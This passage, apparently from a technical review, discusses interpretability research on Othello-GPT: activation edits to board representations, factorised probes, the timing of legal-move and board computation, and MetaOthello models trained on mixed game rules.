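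The result shows that suitable strengths usually exist, which is informative because a useless direction is unlikely to produce one specific set of legal moves at any of ten strengths. It doesn't show that someone who knows only the current and desired boards could choose the edit in advance. A useful control would be to run the same search with random directions. Another would be to choose the strengths on one set of games and test them on a different set.

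An edit of fixed strength may fail simply because a square's colour coordinate starts at different values in different games. Suppose the coordinate is +1 in one game and +3 in another. Adding −2 gives −1 and +1, so the label changes only in the first game. Setting the coordinate to −2 would change the label in both. Nanda suspected that controlling the final value this way would make the edits more reliable.

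A general rule for the edit strength could also replace the search. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, studied a chess-playing transformer and found that the strength should fall exponentially with input length to keep the model's output valid. With such a rule, researchers could test edits without knowing the right answer beforehand.

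### When an edit reaches a neighbouring square

The side effect on B2 in Baldwin's experiment follows from the overlap between directions. Let p and q be the colour directions of two squares, both of length 1, with dot product c. Adding αp changes the first square's reading by α and the second's by cα. If c is 0.3 and α is −4, the second reading falls by 1.2, enough to change the label of a disc at +1. Adding about −4.4p + 1.3q instead would still lower the first reading by 4 but leave the second unchanged. A search over the strengths of several edits can find such combinations if the edits include the overlapping squares.

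Baldwin found that the directions for adjacent squares are more similar than those for distant squares. It was unclear whether this similarity came from the model or the probe.

The factorised probe of Lee and colleagues has one vector per square and one per state, and represents a square's state as the product of the two. Editing a square replaces one such product with another. This changes the reading of a different square in proportion to the dot product of the two square vectors, so an edit has more effect on squares with similar vectors.

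Some of this probe's square vectors must overlap, because the board has 64 squares but each vector has only 52 numbers, so at most 52 of them can be at right angles to one another. The 64 colour readings therefore can't all vary independently. The probe is still accurate, because accuracy requires only the right label for each square, not an exact value. If each vector had 64 numbers, the probe could reproduce the ordinary linear probes exactly, and the factorisation would explain nothing new.

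To see whether the square vectors reflect the layout of the board, Lee and colleagues looked up each vector's nearest neighbours. About 60% were neighbours on the board, and most of the rest were on the same row, column or diagonal. They then predicted the similarity of two square vectors from the number of rows and columns between the squares, and repeated this with two control probes:

| Probe trained on | Variance explained by distance |
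|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 54% |
| Real boards, with a random vector for each square and state | 24% |
| Boards with random colours | 3% |

In the middle row, the statistics of real boards create some overlap even though the underlying vectors have no spatial structure. Othello-GPT's activations show a much stronger pattern, so the probe probably isn't responsible for all of the overlap. But the extra structure may not belong to the squares' own directions, because the activations also contain signals for whole lines of discs, which could make nearby squares look more alike.

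Lee and colleagues also tested whether the 192 directions simply fit into a smaller space. They used singular value decomposition, a way to approximate a matrix, to compress the ordinary probe to the same number of parameters as the factorised probe, and its accuracy fell to 85%. The compressed probe needed about 50% more parameters than the factorised probe to reach 99%. This comparison gives the factorised probe an advantage because it was trained to predict the board, while the compression only kept the weights as close as possible to the originals. A compressed probe trained on the same task would be a better baseline.

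They do not claim that Othello-GPT itself keeps separate square and colour parts, and they do not connect the factorisation to any circuit. If the model used it, attention heads could swap MINE and YOURS on all squares with one operation on the colour part. For now, the factorisation mainly shows that treating the board as 64 separate features is an approximation. The approximation works well for predicting labels, but less well for estimating how an edit will affect nearby squares.

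### When the moves come before the board

If the model always finished computing the board before finding legal moves, the board would be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. To test this, Nanda and colleagues found, at each point in the game, the first layer where the probes got all 64 squares right and the first layer where the logit lens ranked every legal move above every illegal one. From about move 30, the moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

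The two standards aren't equally strict. If each square is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 64 are right on only 53% of boards. A few wrong squares may not affect which moves are legal. Nanda and colleagues therefore also tried accepting boards with 90% of squares right, and then checked only the squares that make each legal move playable. The legal moves still often came before the board later in the game.

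The standard for moves also gets easier to meet as the board fills. With eight legal moves and ten empty squares, picking eight empty squares at random is right one time in 45. With 50 empty squares, it's right about one time in 537 million. If every empty square is legal, the model only has to identify the empty squares, which it can nearly always do after the first attention layer. The model may also get the moves right by chance at one layer and wrong at the next, so it would be more convincing to count only layers after which the moves stay correct.

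Nanda and colleagues suggested simpler end-game cues that don't need the whole board, and these could explain this. But the board still matters late in the game. When they repeated the edits on 1,000 positions after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, a 94% reduction, compared with 96% in the main experiment. Changing a disc's owner could not have done this if the final predictions depended only on which squares were empty.

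They called this the multiple circuits hypothesis, in which one circuit makes a quick prediction and another uses the board. Their other explanation is gradual refinement, in which each layer improves an estimate already in the residual stream, so a rough board and a rough set of moves can develop together. In the end game, simple cues may be enough to get the moves right in early layers, and later layers then improve the prediction using more of the board.

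Accuracy rises steadily from layer to layer for the board, flipped discs and legal moves, which gives some support to gradual refinement. Nanda also noticed that layers 3 and 4 often did similar things, as did layers 5 and 6. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write the board while others use it.

The explanations are compatible, and the end-game edits don't distinguish between them. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, so a simple circuit that reads a few colours would also have received the new label. A more direct test would remove the neurons that detect lines of discs, both early and late in the game, and measure the effect on moves that are legal along exactly one line. If the model has a separate end-game circuit, removing these neurons should do less damage late in the game.

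The board probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model tracks the board less accurately because it has an easier way to find legal moves, or uses another method because the board becomes too hard to compute in long games.

### Does anything besides the board affect the moves?

Two different games can lead to the same board with the same player to move. If the model's predictions depended only on the board, they would be the same for both games. Cao and colleagues describe work by Keyon Vafa and others that compared such games. The model trained on random games treated equal boards as the same state, but the one trained on championship games did not. The championship model predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced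 even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones.

This supports the claim that the board state works as a separate module in the version of Othello-GPT that most circuit research uses, at least for which moves the model treats as legal. It also shows that training on Othello doesn't guarantee such a module. A human player's next move depends on skill and habits, and earlier moves can contain hints about both that the board alone doesn't.

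Baldwin's replacement experiment tests the same claim by replacing the model's residual stream with one that contains only a board. In one example, the model still clearly separated legal from illegal moves. But the probabilities weren't perfect, so the model may normally use something else from the stream, such as the stage of the game. The real game could also have interfered, because later attention heads still read its earlier positions. The experiment therefore can't rule out causal completeness, though it shows that the board can provide most of the information the model needs to find legal moves.

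The model's representation of the board also depends on what the board is used for. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained their own model on random Othello games and compared squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that don't. Linear probes were better at reading the squares that do, and the gap grew in deeper layers. If a module simply stored the board for any later use, there would be no obvious reason for those squares to be easier to read.

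They traced this difference to the training signal, which they split into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next move at the same position. Another part, which they call pre-caching, comes from later positions whose attention heads read the current one. The third comes from sharing the same weights across positions, so that what the model learns at one position affects the others. They retrained the model from the same starting point and measured how far each part pushed the board features towards their final form. Positive values mean that it helped:

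| Part of the signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Predicting the next move clearly helped the model represent the relevant squares, but its effect on the other squares was indistinguishable from zero. Those squares improved mainly through shared weights, with a smaller contribution from pre-caching. This makes sense because discs that don't affect the next move may matter several moves later, when attention heads use their earlier colours. Both the move predictor at the current position and the board circuits at later positions therefore use the board state.

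### Two sets of rules in one model

If the board is a separate module, a model trained on two games might store both boards in the same directions and use different circuits to apply the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this by training transformers of Othello-GPT's size on pairs of games. Each mixed model saw 20 million games of each kind, with no label to identify the rules. They paired standard Othello with three variants:

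| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line |
| DelFlank | discs start in a different layout, a move must be next to one of the player's own discs, and captured discs disappear |
| Iago | the rules stay the same, but the tokens stand for different squares |

The board directions for Othello and NoMidFlip had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and later layers, compared with about 0.67 for Othello and DelFlank. Chawla and colleagues edited the board in one game with directions from a probe trained on the other, using a fixed strength of 5. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe.

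The DelFlank result is better evidence for a separate board module because the two games have different rules for legal moves. Circuits that check for captures and circuits that check for neighbouring discs can apparently both respond to the same board directions. The directions don't have to match exactly for this to work, since one with a similarity of 0.67 to the correct direction still pushes the activations along it at two thirds of full strength, and editing every layer may be enough to compensate.

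For Iago, by contrast, the board directions had a similarity of only 0.03 to those for standard Othello, no more than chance. A single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. Applying one such rotation to the activations of an Othello game, at any layer but the last, gave nearly perfect predictions for the corresponding Iago game. Chawla and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned the same abstract structure for both games. At the level of circuits, however, this looks more like two copies of a module than one shared module, because a neuron that responds to a colour direction for Othello would barely respond to the matching direction for Iago.

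Othello and NoMidFlip also show how conflicting rules affect a shared board. The rules differ only when a move captures three or more discs in a line, so the same moves can be legal in both games but leave some discs with different colours. On the squares where this happens, the directions for the two games were less alike, especially in the last three layers. In the final layer, the probability that a square's state differed between the games explained 95% of the variation in how similar the directions were.

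Chawla and colleagues traced the circuit that determines which game's rules the model applies. The MLP in the fourth layer writes a signal mostly for squares where the two games' boards differ. One attention head in the fifth layer passes on much of the information about which game it is, and that layer's MLP then adds to it. To test this circuit, they used move sequences possible in both games and measured the probability on moves legal in only one. Without intervention, 48% of that probability was on Othello moves. Pushing the circuit towards Othello raised the share to 68%, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. A similar push to the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

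In a related experiment, adding a direction for NoMidFlip in the fifth layer made legal NoMidFlip moves more likely, but barely changed how well later layers represented the NoMidFlip board, even on squares where the games disagree. In this mixed model, the state is therefore causally complete only if it includes both possible boards and the probability of each game. The ordinary Othello-GPT has only one set of rules, so it doesn't need this extra signal.

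The model doesn't keep two boards when one game is very unlikely. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Othello after ten moves. When Chawla and colleagues gave the model longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe for the Othello board was about 99% accurate in the fifth layer, while one for the DelFlank board reached 67%. Pushing the model towards DelFlank in the second layer raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77% and made the model strongly favour DelFlank moves. The same push in the fifth layer had almost no effect, presumably because the model had already selected the Othello board.
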